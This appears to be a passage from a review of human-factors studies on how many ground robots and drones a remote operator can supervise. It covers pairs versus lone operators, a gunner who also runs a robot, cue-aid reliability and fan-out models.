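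The lone operators also had less experience with ground robots than the pairs, averaging 2.7 years against 3.5. If they watched the five robots after working alone, practice may have helped them there. The researchers were improving the design step by step, testing each version on a few experts, which is a good way to identify an unworkable set-up but not to measure how much worse it is.

The result for five robots leaves more unanswered, because nobody in that condition had to drive. If each robot needed a human driver, five robots would take six people, compared with ten if a pair ran each robot. But the observer would have to alert five drivers, and the pairs already had trouble stopping one robot in time. Porat and colleagues also do not report how many events occurred in this condition. At 100 events an hour for each robot, the observer would have faced one about every 7 seconds.

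The simulation also presented a steady stream of hazards, so it did not test whether operators would still be paying attention when the first hazard appeared after a quiet night.

### The same team's drone studies

Porat and colleagues found that one person could supervise about 15 drones when supervising meant only checking for technical faults. Five operators each began with five drones. They compared 13 readings from each drone with the values on a paper checklist, and could see only one drone's readings at a time. Checking a drone took 5 minutes, so a full round took 25. Operators noticed most faults late, took 13 minutes on average to find the cause, and could not imagine coping with a sixth drone.

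The researchers then changed the display in stages, at least a month apart. Once software marked each reading as normal, borderline or faulty, and showed all the drones together, operators detected most faults in about 5 seconds. A later version showed one status icon per drone on a map and alerted operators when a drone left its route. With this version, operators noticed a drone off its route in 5 seconds instead of 3 minutes, and managed 15 to 17 drones. After the researchers added graphs of each reading over time, operators found the cause of a fault within 5 minutes in 95% of cases, but they could supervise only about 10 drones because diagnosis took more of their attention.

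One operator could handle at most about three drones when directing their cameras and carrying out a mission. In one test, ten operators tracking a vehicle through a city kept it locked in view 31% of the time with one drone and 42% with two, the second of which automatically positioned itself relative to the first. When they had three drones with separate jobs (guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline), seven of the ten gave up before the scenarios ended.

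Another study compared teams with single operators who had the same number of drones. All the drones watched one building, and operators reported vehicles going in and out. Two people with two drones missed about as many vehicles as one person with two, and described the work as calm to the point of boredom. With three drones, a team of three missed significantly fewer vehicles than a lone operator (1% against 3%). But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, against 8% for the lone operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 3.5. The three-drone comparison was uneven because only the lone operators had software tools, such as one that made a camera revisit a list of points.

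With four drones, operators working alone felt lost and some ignored one of the pictures, while teams of four talked constantly and took a long time to coordinate. Porat and colleagues concluded that one person does better than a team when the tasks are similar or the views overlap, and that a team does better otherwise. This fits the fence study, where one person did well when running the same search on five robots but badly when doing two different jobs on a single robot.

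They give two main reasons why navigation is harder on the ground. Ground robots had less autonomy, so their operators had to pay more attention to driving. Satellite positioning also helps ground robots less than drones. An error of one or two metres hardly matters to a drone in open air, but on a patrol track three metres wide it could put a ground robot into a ditch or the fence.

These reasons are plausible, but the studies did not test them directly. In the drone tracking study, the aircraft navigated under management by exception, while the ground robot had no driving automation. The poor results of the lone ground operators therefore reflect the demands of manual driving more than the difference between air and ground.

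### Pairs against single operators elsewhere

Matheson, Donmez and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled comparison at the University of Toronto, described in *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle*. In it, 24 students operated a simulated vehicle that searches for chemical, radiological and other hazards. Eight worked alone, driving with the arrow keys and running the sensors with a mouse. The other 16 worked in eight pairs, in which one person drove while the other ran the sensors and gave directions. Each person or pair searched a tunnel network for one gas source and a school for three radiation sources, in balanced order.

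Pairs finished both missions significantly faster than lone operators, but the number of collisions and errors did not differ significantly. Matheson and colleagues suggest that operators may have kept their accuracy steady and let their speed vary. On the fence patrol, the robot moved at only 7 km/h, so a lone operator may have been less able to slow down and may have had more late and missed detections instead.

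In the Toronto experiment, some of the time went to looking back and forth between the two screens. In the school, which had more obstacles, people working alone switched screens about twice as often as both members of a pair combined. Pairs that talked more also switched more, and pairs that switched more took longer.

Pairs and single operators did not differ on any NASA-TLX workload scale, although pairs found the system easier to use. With only eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in workload. Matheson and colleagues think extra training might remove the lone operator's disadvantage, but they did not test this.

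A pair also uses twice the labour, so it must finish in less than half the time to search more per person-hour than a single operator. Pairs therefore make the most sense when a quick answer matters more than staff time, or when a miss would have serious consequences.

The largest reported advantage for teams comes from seven University of Central Florida studies of reconnaissance in a simulated Iraqi city. Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues report in *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming* that two-person teams outperformed individuals, especially in difficult conditions, and by nearly 200% in the most extreme cases. Because this figure is a maximum, it is a poor guide to the usual benefit of a second operator.

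Barnes and colleagues reported that operators of ground and air vehicles worked together better when they could see each other's pictures than when they could only exchange text messages. But when they could also hand control of their sensors to each other, performance fell and workload rose. In the worst conditions, they did no better than teams with text alone. Barnes and colleagues think that operators had trouble with the other vehicle's viewpoint. Brief training in how ground and aerial views relate improved performance. For a fence patrol, this suggests that the observer should see the driver's video but not casually take over the steering.

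### People who operate guard robots

There appears to be no published controlled experiment on remote operators of guard or patrol robots at military bases or commercial sites. The closest is probably a usability test of a display that separates patrol from inspection, reported in *Optimal Interaction Design of Remote Operator Interfaces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The robot in that test inspects utility tunnels, and its operator is not looking for intruders. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, lists pavement deliveries, search and rescue and hazardous areas among the settings where people monitor robots remotely, but does not list guarding.

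Studies of passers-by who meet a guard robot can show whether people feel safe near the robot or obey it, but not whether the person watching its video would notice an intruder.

The evidence on operators therefore comes from descriptions and field trials. Israel's Guardium robot patrolled the Gaza border from 2009. The Israeli army (IDF, 2012) wrote that its operators took a four-month course and then watched a screen without interruption in six-hour shifts, six times as long as a trial in the fence study. *Israel Touts Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operations* (DefenceTalk, 2012) describes operators working in a pair.

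By late 2014, according to The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol*, the vehicle followed a programmed route and operators took over the steering only to stop or look more closely. This removed much of the driving that the lone operators in the simulation had been unable to handle. The unit was preparing to run supply vehicles away from the charted path. Its commander expected this to be much harder than flying drones, because the vehicles would face fallen trees and wires and uneven ground, and because drone operators have flight controllers to guide them.

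Guards at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama tried warehouse robots much earlier, in a 1998 trial that Laird, Everett and colleagues describe in *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*. The robots patrolled by themselves, and the software alerted a guard only when something unusual happened. The developers had designed the control system for up to 32 vehicles, but the depot had two.

Guards received about two hours of training, which Laird and colleagues admit was far too little. Some ran the system more than others, and some refused to run it. Twice, for unknown reasons, a guard stopped a robot while it was charging, which left it unable to return to patrol. The guards could not tell from the map where the warehouse was, so the developers added the surrounding buildings and an arrow pointing north. Laird and colleagues did not measure how well the guards detected intruders or how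 much work the robots saved them.

*Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards* (Delshad Sisi and Linke, 2025) gives better figures on what remote operators did. It covers a six-month trial in 2024 in which two robot dogs guarded a California Department of Transportation yard in San Bernardino. Staff at the security company Asylon drove the robots remotely, with 30-minute patrols planned back to back through nights and weekends.

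Between May and September, an average weekday night had 10.8 gaps in patrolling of 17.6 minutes each on average, or about three of the ten and a half hours that the researchers analysed. Some gaps were short changeovers between robots, and operators also paused patrols in the rain. But gaps of more than half an hour meant that operators had missed whole patrols, and Delshad Sisi and Linke conclude that weather and technical faults cannot account for all of these. One operator also steered a robot into a bush and broke its camera, which put it out of action for 72 hours, and another blew a fuse in a charging station.

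The yard had no reported thefts during the trial, after four confirmed incidents in the previous five months. The robots may have deterred thieves, but the trial covered only one yard for six months, so the drop could also be chance. The drop is also weak evidence about the operators, since a visible robot could deter a thief even if nobody was watching its video.

Delshad Sisi and Linke tested the operators directly only once, when a yard employee posed as an intruder at 9 p.m. The operators skipped the patrol due at that time, so the man waited more than 45 minutes. An operator eventually found him opening toolboxes on parked trucks and followed him with a robot for about ten minutes. A second robot then watched him until he left.

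When a man opened toolboxes in the yard, the operators reported him by email but did not call the highway patrol, which was standing by. They correctly decided that he was an employee because he wore a badge, closed the toolboxes again and made no attempt to hide. Their instructions had told them to judge people by behaviour. The researchers found this rule too subjective and changed it, so that operators had to treat any suspicious person in the yard after 8 p.m. as an intruder. The trial ended before the researchers could stage another break-in.

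## A tank gunner who also runs a robot

In the fence patrol studies, operators had no duties besides the robot. An army on the move may not be able to spare a soldier just to run a robot, so the US Army Research Laboratory tested whether a tank gunner could run one and still protect the tank. Jessie Chen, who led the 2010 review of supervisory control, ran the three main experiments with different colleagues. Students acted as the gunners.

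### The workload model that picked the gunner

The Army was planning a tank lighter than its M1 as part of Future Combat Systems, a programme the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* (Joyner, 2006), a master's thesis on the first experiment, describes a plan for each platoon to have three tanks and one armed robot. Each tank would carry a commander, a gunner and a driver, and none of these nine soldiers would have the robot as their main job.

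In 2005, D. K. Mitchell of the Army Research Laboratory modelled the crew's work with software called IMPRINT. The software simulates each person's tasks, which can overlap, and tracks that person's workload from moment to moment. The gunner was overloaded least often, so Mitchell concluded that the gunner could also run the robot.

The model's results also raised doubts about having a gunner run a robot. The simulated gunner sometimes stopped finding and firing at targets to deal with the robot, which could get the crew killed. The gunner was consistently overloaded whenever the robot needed teleoperation.

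Joyner writes that an earlier IMPRINT comparison of two-person and three-person crews led the Army to raise the planned crew of this tank from two to three. But a workload model like IMPRINT relies on estimates of how demanding each task is, and it cannot show how many targets a busy gunner will miss. To measure that, Chen and Joyner tested people in a simulated tank.

### Gunnery with a robot on the side

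Twenty students from the University of Central Florida each sat in front of two screens. The right-hand screen showed the view from the tank, and a joystick turned the view, zoomed and fired. The students controlled the robot through the left-hand screen. In each 15-minute run, the tank drove itself along a 4.3-kilometre route past ten enemy and ten neutral targets, such as civilians. The students had to fire at the enemies and call out the neutral targets. About every 33 seconds, a recorded voice asked them a question to imitate talk among the crew. Some questions required them to recognise call signs, and others to work out which direction the enemy lay from the robot.

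The students did this with no robot and with three kinds of robot task. When monitoring, they only watched video from a robot that drove without stopping, and reported any targets. When managing a semi-autonomous robot, which drove itself between checkpoints and stopped at each one to scan for targets, they checked its still pictures, marked targets on a map and sent reports. When teleoperating, they also steered the robot and searched for targets themselves.

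| Robot task | Targets found from the tank, of 20 | Questions answered correctly | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 92% | 22.4 |
| Monitoring | 12.2 | 92% | 29.1 |
| Managing | 10.0 | 86% | 35.5 |
| Teleoperating | 9.3 | 86% | 43.0 |

Students acting as gunners lost nearly a third of the targets when they teleoperated the robot. They lost 1.4 targets when they monitored it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The largest drop, 2.2 targets, was between monitoring the robot and managing it. When the robot drove itself, they regained less than one target in 20 compared with teleoperating, because they still had to examine pictures and file reports.

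The workload scores can be compared only within this experiment. Students in the two later experiments rated teleoperation at about 70 and 78, so Joyner probably scored the questionnaire differently.

Students also did worse on the robot's mission when they had to do gunnery at the same time. In their summary of the experiment in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) report that students with the semi-autonomous robot found only 53% of its targets. That figure probably counts only human targets, since Joyner gives 52% for those and 67.5% when vehicles are included. Students whose only job was the semi-autonomous robot found 80%. With teleoperation, students found 74% alongside gunnery and 82% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

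These percentages understate the loss, because Joyner calculated them only from the checkpoints each student completed. Students with both jobs completed 4.35 of the six checkpoints on average. Those who had only the robot completed 5.4 when it drove itself and all six when they steered. If the targets were spread evenly, students with both jobs found roughly half of all the targets on the robot's route, compared with 72% and 82% for those who had only the robot.

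On the road between checkpoints, the students found 35% of targets with the semi-autonomous robot and 52% when they steered. At the checkpoints, the difference was smaller (61% against 68%) and not significant. Joyner suggests that the students ignored the video while the robot was moving and waited for the sound that announced a possible target. Steering requires watching the video to see the road, so handing over the driving removed one reason to watch it.

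Joyner also made the robot's surroundings harder to search by raising the number of neutral targets from one to three per enemy. The share of the robot's targets that the students found then fell by 7 or 8 percentage points, but their gunnery did not get significantly worse. This suggests that they let the robot's search get worse instead of taking more time away from gunnery.

Students with better spatial ability, meaning skill at mental rotation and orientation, found more targets from the tank. While teleoperating, those who scored in the upper half on an orientation test found 10.4 targets, and the rest found 8.1.

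### Reliable cues through a vibrating belt

Gunnery and robot control compete because both need the eyes, a sense of direction and a hand on a joystick. The researchers chose touch because the gunner was not already using that sense. Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes an experiment in which 20 students did the gunnery, robot and question tasks with help from simulated target recognition software.

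The software signaled where enemies were through a belt with eight small vibrators. An enemy behind the gunner set off the vibrator on the spine. As the gunner turned the view to the right, the vibration moved along the right side of the body, reaching the navel when the enemy was in view. Each student managed a semi-autonomous robot in three runs and teleoperated one in three others. One run of each kind had no cues, one had the belt, and one had the belt plus red icons around a small diagram of the tank. The cues caught every enemy and gave no false alarms, but they did not cover neutral targets.

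With cues, the students found significantly more enemies, over 84% of them. They also found more of the robot's targets while teleoperating, answered more of the spoken questions correctly and rated their workload lower. Chen explains that the cues turned a search that had needed constant looking into a series of short interruptions, so the students knew when they could safely attend to the robot.

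Multiple resource theory, a standard account of multitasking, does not easily explain the gain on the spoken questions. According to the theory, tasks interfere less when they use different senses, so an easier visual search should make little difference to listening. Chen takes the result as support for the view that all tasks also draw on one general supply of attention.

When students teleoperated the robot without cues, those with better spatial ability found more of its targets. Cues eliminated this gap by helping students with weaker spatial ability catch up.

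The software did not cue neutral targets, and the students found only 28% of them when they had cues for enemies, compared with 45% without cues. Chen treats this as a sign of complacency, because the students had stopped looking around for themselves. That is slightly harsh, since the software never missed an enemy and the students had no reason to check it for enemies. Their mistake was to look at the screen only when cued, although the cues covered only half of their task. In combat, the software might not recognise a civilian beside the target, or an enemy in an unfamiliar vehicle.

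### Compliance and reliance

All target recognition software makes mistakes, and its designers have to choose which kind it makes more often. A false-alarm-prone aid gives an alert on weak evidence, so it detects nearly all enemies but also flags bushes and farmers. If the designers require strong evidence instead, the result is a miss-prone aid, which rarely interrupts the gunner but misses some enemies.

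The psychologist Joachim Meyer argued that compliance (acting on an aid's alerts) and reliance (trusting that all is well when it gives none) are separate responses. In Meyer's account, false alarms reduce compliance, so the gunner ignores alerts and the gunnery gets worse. Misses reduce reliance, so the gunner keeps searching by eye and does worse at controlling the robot and at other tasks.

Earlier experiments with simulated drones gave mixed support. In a 2006 study, Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found that false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. A year later, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms harmed both. They proposed that false alarms lower people's trust in the aid as a whole, so people also stop trusting it when it gives no alert. Chen and Terrence suspected that differences between people explained the conflicting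 results, and tested this on the gunner.

### Two aids that are both right 60% of the time

Chen and Terrence gave half of 24 students an aid prone to false alarms and the other half an aid prone to misses. Both aids used the belt and the icons together. Each student faced 20 occasions in a run, ten with an enemy present and ten without.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
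| Enemy present, alert | 10 | 2 |
| Enemy present, silence | 0 | 8 |
| No enemy, alert | 8 | 0 |
| No enemy, silence | 2 | 10 |
| Correct responses | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Alerts that were right | 10 of 18 (56%) | 2 of 2 |
| Silences that were right | 2 of 2 | 10 of 18 (56%) |

Both aids are 60% reliable, but a gunner should use them differently. With the false-alarm-prone aid, the gunner should act on every alert and can relax when there is none. The gunner then turns to look 18 times in 15 minutes, or once every 50 seconds, and finds all ten enemies. The other eight alerts are false alarms. The miss-prone aid saves the gunner almost no work, because it signals only two of the ten enemies. The gunner should act on both alerts but must also search the whole time to find the other eight.

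The researchers told the students that the cues were unreliable. Each student then did three 15-minute runs in balanced order, one each with the monitoring, managing and teleoperating tasks. The table shows the average percentage of targets found.

| Targets | Aid | Monitoring | Managing | Teleoperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies near the tank | False-alarm-prone | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| | Miss-prone | 61% | 53% | 50% |
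| Neutral targets near the tank | False-alarm-prone | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| | Miss-prone | 58% | 47% | 41% |
| Robot's targets | False-alarm-prone | 91% | 64% | 77% |
| | Miss-prone | 91% | 74% | 64% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid found more enemies in all three runs than those with the miss-prone aid, but with 12 students per aid the difference was not significant. Chen later analysed these scores together with those from the reliable cues, leaving out the monitoring runs, and the advantage of the false-alarm-prone aid over the miss-prone one was significant.

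Neither aid seems to have raised the total number of targets, enemy and neutral, that the students found near the tank. With the false-alarm-prone aid, students found 55% of these targets while monitoring the robot, 50% while managing it and 48% while teleoperating it. With the miss-prone aid, they found 60%, 50% and 46%. Joyner's students, who had no aid, found 61%, 50% and 47%. The comparison is rough because Joyner tested different students, who also had to fire at some distant targets beyond their view, but it suggests that the false-alarm-prone aid mostly shifted attention from neutral targets to enemies. A tank crew might accept that trade, although it would leave the gunner less aware of civilians.

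Meyer's account explains the teleoperating results best. When teleoperating, students with the miss-prone aid found significantly fewer of the robot's targets than those with the false-alarm-prone aid (64% against 77%), presumably because they had to keep checking the tank's surroundings. They found more in the managing runs, but not significantly more, and the monitoring runs showed no difference. Chen and Terrence conclude that misses harm the other task only when that task is demanding.

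The students' workload depended much more on what they did with the robot than on the aid. They rated their workload at 61 when monitoring the robot, 70 when managing it and 78 when teleoperating it. Average workload did not differ significantly between the aids.

### Attentional control

Chen and Terrence also asked the students to rate their own attentional control, their ability to focus and switch attention, using a questionnaire with statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another". The psychologists who developed the questionnaire found that people who score high on it are better at ignoring distractions in a laboratory test, but Chen's earlier experiments had found only a fairly weak link between scores and performance on several tasks at once. The researchers split the students at the median score into a high and a low group.

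The two groups reacted differently to the aids. The table averages the share of enemies that they found over the three runs.

| Attentional control | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 73% (5 students) | 50% (7 students) |
| High | 60% (7 students) | 62% (5 students) |

Students with low attentional control did much better with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the other aid. They seem to have acted on its alerts, false or not, which is the right way to use it. Students with high attentional control did about equally well with either aid. Following every alert from the false-alarm-prone aid would have led them to all ten enemies, but they found only 60%, so they must have ignored some correct alerts.

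Chen and Terrence conclude that false alarms did more harm to people with high attentional control, and misses did more harm to people with low attentional control. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. For people with high attentional control, the harm from false alarms appears in the robot's targets, where the effect was significant, and in the neutral targets, but not in the enemies they found, where the two aids differ by only 2 points. Chen and Terrence report the effect on neutral targets as significant too, but their test statistic, F(1, 16) = 3.6, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

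These results are fragile because the groups were small. When the researchers also divided the students by spatial ability, two of the eight groups had only one member. One student with low attentional control and high spatial ability found every enemy in all three runs with the false-alarm-prone aid. Without that student, the 73% in the table falls to 66%, which is still well above the 50% for the miss-prone aid.

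Among students with low attentional control, most who received the false-alarm-prone aid also had low spatial ability, while most who received the miss-prone aid had high spatial ability. Students with better spatial ability generally did better at gunnery, so this imbalance should have narrowed the gap between the aids for the low-attentional-control group and cannot easily explain its size.

With the miss-prone aid, students with low attentional control found 60% of the enemies while monitoring the robot, 49% while managing it and 40% while teleoperating it. Students with high attentional control found between 60% and 64% in all three conditions. Chen and Terrence interpreted the decline as growing overreliance, with the low-control students more likely to trust that no alert meant no enemy as they got busier.

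Overload could produce the same decline. Even at 40%, the low group found twice as many enemies as the aid pointed out, so they had not stopped searching. They may have been people who struggle to do two jobs at once and were getting almost no help. Records of where the students looked would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not collect them.

The two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid, but they used it differently. Chen and Terrence suspect that self-confidence explains this, since people who think they are good at doing several tasks at once may prefer to search for themselves. The questionnaire records people's opinions of themselves, so it may measure this confidence as much as any skill. Chen and Terrence recommend that future studies also test how well people actually switch attention.

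Students who rated their attention as poor also benefited from automation in the larger reconnaissance experiment by Chen, Drexler and colleagues, spotting more threats when the robot drove itself. Both results fit the idea that such people benefit more from automation that takes over work, provided it does not fail without alerting them.

The students also preferred different cues. With the reliable aid, 65% relied mainly on the belt and 15% on the icons. With the unreliable aids, 41% relied mainly on the belt and 36% on the icons. In both experiments, those with better spatial ability tended to favour the belt. Chen thinks that students with lower spatial ability found it harder to turn a vibration into a direction. But reading an icon takes their eyes off the scene, so Chen suggests drawing the cue directly on the gunner's view instead.

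### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Designers of alerts often quote a rule that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. The rule comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2005 synthesis of published experiments. Chen and Terrence quote them as calling 0.70 the "cross-over point." Wickens and Dixon also found that people often ignore alerts from aids less reliable than this.

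Chen and Terrence point out that Wickens and Dixon's own research was on people monitoring simulated drone displays without touch cues. A drone operator watching for a faulty gauge can usually check it directly, but a gunner who is also steering a robot cannot easily search in every direction, so even a poor aid might be more useful to the gunner. Chen and Terrence chose aids with 60% reliability to see whether misses and false alarms would have stronger effects when people were this busy.

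Their results do not fit the rule well. Students with low attentional control did not ignore the false-alarm-prone aid, and seem to have done well because they followed it. Students with either aid also did not find clearly fewer targets near the tank than Joyner's students did without one. However, the experiment had no runs without an aid, so it cannot show whether the same people would do better or worse with a 60% aid than with none. Nobody in this series compared an aid just below the threshold with one just above it.

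A simulated driving study that Chen cites gives another reason for doubt. Cristy Ho and colleagues found that vibrating alerts sped up drivers' responses even when the position of the vibration did not predict where the danger was. A gunner absorbed in a robot's video may likewise benefit from a reminder to look around, even if it doesn't indicate where to look.

The bigger problem with the rule is that overall reliability depends on how common targets are. In the gunner experiment, half of the occasions involved an enemy, a far higher share than on most patrols. Suppose a crew uses the same two aids on 1,000 occasions, only ten of which involve an enemy.

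The false-alarm-prone aid still catches all ten enemies, but it also gives an alert on 792 of the 990 empty occasions (80%). It is right on 208 occasions out of 1,000, so its reliability drops from 60% to 21%. The miss-prone aid catches only two enemies but stays silent on all 990 empty occasions, which makes it 99% reliable. Under the 70% rule, the army should buy the miss-prone aid, even though it misses eight of the ten enemies.

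Neither figure is enough to show which aid is better. A gunner who gets 792 false alarms for every ten real ones would soon switch the belt off, and one who trusts a 99% reliable aid could be killed by an enemy it misses. Designers therefore need to know what share of enemies an aid detects and how many false alarms it gives per hour, measured at a realistic rate of enemy contact.

Whether an aid is worse than nothing also depends on how well the person does alone. People who ignore an aid do about as well as they would without it, apart from the distraction. An aid does harm when people follow it even though they are more accurate on their own, or when they stop searching because they have it. A rested gunner with no robot might find nearly every enemy and be better off without a poor aid. Joyner's students found about half of the targets near the tank while managing or teleoperating a robot,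 so an aid would have had to be very bad to mislead them into doing much worse.

An aid can improve overall performance and still lead people into errors. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues that used a fault-diagnosis aid that was only occasionally wrong. The aid improved performance overall, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it. The reliable cues in the gunner series had a similar drawback, as students who used them missed more of the neutral targets than students who used either unreliable aid.

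The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning that poor alerts can do harm, but the gunner experiments do not support it as a requirement for a tank. They also leave out the real consequences of false alarms. In the simulator, a false alarm led only to a glance and a movement of the joystick. In live gunnery, the crew may swing a real gun towards a farmer, and in combat they may look the wrong way while someone else fires at them. Lowering the alert threshold to help a gunner who is busy with a robot could make such errors more frequent, and none of the three experiments measured how often students fired at the wrong target.

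## How many ground robots one person can manage

Students who worked as gunners while teleoperating one robot in the tank simulator lost nearly a third of the targets near the tank. An operator with no other job can run several robots if each can work for a while without help. The number of robots that one person can keep usefully busy at once is called the fan-out.

### Time alone and time with the operator

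The simplest model of fan-out uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the operator ignores it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Olsen and Goodrich introduced fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, together with a measure of how much of the operator's attention one robot uses.

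Suppose a patrol robot can drive by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Each round takes 75 seconds, so the robot uses 15/75, or a fifth, of the operator's time. Five of these robots would use all of it:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (60 + 15) ÷ 15 = 5.

The fan-out rises to 9 if each robot can drive alone for 120 seconds, or if a better screen cuts the attention each robot needs from 15 seconds to 7.5.

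The answer of five assumes that a robot keeps working during its 15 seconds with the operator, for example while the operator steers it round a log. If it has to stand still while the operator studies the map, only four of the five robots are working at any moment. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), therefore calculate fan-out by dividing a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot makes progress after each command, whether or not the operator is watching. The robot that keeps moving has an activity time of 75 seconds and a fan-out of 5, while the one that stands still has an activity time of 60 seconds and a fan-out of 4. A car makes progress only while somebody drives it, so its fan-out is about 1.

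### Waiting for the operator

Five robots fill the operator's time exactly only if they need help one after another. Real robots get stuck at irregular moments, and when two need help at once, one has to wait. If neglect and interaction times average 60 and 15 seconds and follow exponential distributions (the usual assumption in queueing theory), a robot in a group of five waits an average of about 19 seconds each time it needs help. On average, one of the five is idle while it waits. With three robots, the average wait drops to about 7 seconds.

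A robot also waits when the operator is free but has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added both kinds of waiting to the model. The waits go into the denominator with the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Without waiting, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5, as before. If each robot waits 7 seconds for its turn and another 8 seconds before the operator notices it, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

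In a simulation with drones, Cummings and Mitchell's predictions of how many one person could manage fell by up to 67% when they included the waits, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. The predictions still fell by 36% under management by exception, in which the vehicles act unless the operator objects. A 36% cut would reduce the five robots in the example to about three, and a 67% cut would leave fewer than two.

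This way of counting is cautious because it treats the time a robot waits in the queue as operator work, although the operator spends that time getting another robot moving. The caution makes sense when waiting is dangerous, as it is for a scout robot stopped in the open. The original formula may be better for a robot stuck in a locked warehouse.

### What the formula leaves out

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Checking and recalling take longer with more robots, so each added robot increases the interaction time for the others.

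Operators' trust in a robot also affects how long they leave it alone. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those seen when operators controlled the robots. Operators redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and often gave robots only short trips because they did not trust them with longer ones.

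The model also assumes that the robots are alike, work independently and get attention one at a time. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme keep these assumptions but argue that average neglect and interaction times are too crude to predict performance. They simulate how a vehicle's condition changes with and without attention, which vehicle the operator chooses, and how long the choice takes. Their model still does not fit robots that have to cooperate, such as two pushing the same box, because neither can make progress while the operator neglects the other.

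Operators may also stop working the way the model assumes. In an experiment reported in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 23 people guided teams of three simulated robots to goals. In the most complex environment, teams with two or three teleoperated robots did better than the model predicted. The operators spread the robots out, guided whichever one was near a goal, and ignored distant goals, instead of taking each robot to its own goal in turn.

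The formula can therefore be too pessimistic. However, Perkins (2025) concludes in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* that existing fan-out models are often too optimistic, because their variables mix up what the robot can do with how the person behaves.

The biggest omission may be the soldier's other duties. In the example, a soldier who can spare a third of their time for robots has a fan-out of 1.7, not 5. Searching the video also takes time. A robot parked at a crossroads may need no steering for an hour, but somebody has to watch its video unless software can search it reliably.

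Operators also have to notice some errors that robots cannot detect. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chadwick in which people ran one, two or four ground robots that mostly drove themselves. Sometimes a robot worked correctly but did the wrong thing for the situation, such as heading somewhere it should not go. Limits on the operators' attention showed most clearly when they had to notice these errors.

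### Eighteen robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots that had to find and touch ten targets in a maze. The operator dragged a marker to set each robot's goal, and parts of the maze stayed hidden until a robot reached them. The first participants were paid however they performed, and some made little effort. The researchers then had people race in groups of eight for cash prizes, which gave higher and more uniform results. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and fan-out was measured as the average number in motion.

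| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% of maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% of maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight and stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path round nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The study tested the equation indirectly, because nobody can time how long an operator spends thinking about a robot. All three types of robot had the same controls, so they should have needed about the same effort per interaction. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave similar values, between 2.7 and 3.4, and the differences were not statistically significant. On a smaller screen, which forced people to scroll around the maze, the value rose by 25% to 46% and the fan-out of the path-planning robots dropped from 5.1 to 4.0. The equation worked less well when people could barely keep one robot going, because they spent nearly all their time entering commands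 and little planning.

Faster robots reached obstacles sooner and needed help more often. When the speed of the bouncing robots rose fivefold, their fan-out dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, but the total distance they covered per second still rose by about 80%. An army that wants to cover ground quickly could therefore do better with two fast robots than with four slow ones.

The figure of nine is the number of robots in motion. It doesn't show that a person with nine robots finds targets sooner than a person with six. Testing that would require giving people different numbers of robots. The simulated robots also never crashed or fell into holes, so operators could trust them more than real ones.

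### Adding robots until the search gets worse

Trouvain and Wolf had people inspect set locations with two, four or eight simulated ground robots. According to Chen and colleagues, people completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. After reaching their locations, robots waited more than twice as long for the operator in groups of four as in groups of two, and people had trouble keeping more than two active at once. Workload rose slightly from two robots to four and significantly with eight.

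The limit was higher in other simulations. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) had people search for disaster victims with 4, 8 or 12 robots. They did best with eight. Workload rose with each increase in the number of robots, and performance per robot fell. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reported the same pattern when people both set the routes and searched through the robots' cameras.

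Both papers suggest a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control. The lower end of that range is doubtful, because a search that goes best with eight robots when only 4, 8 and 12 are tested could have its true peak at six or ten. Eight robots find more victims than four but fewer than twice as many, and they cost twice as much, so four may be the better purchase.

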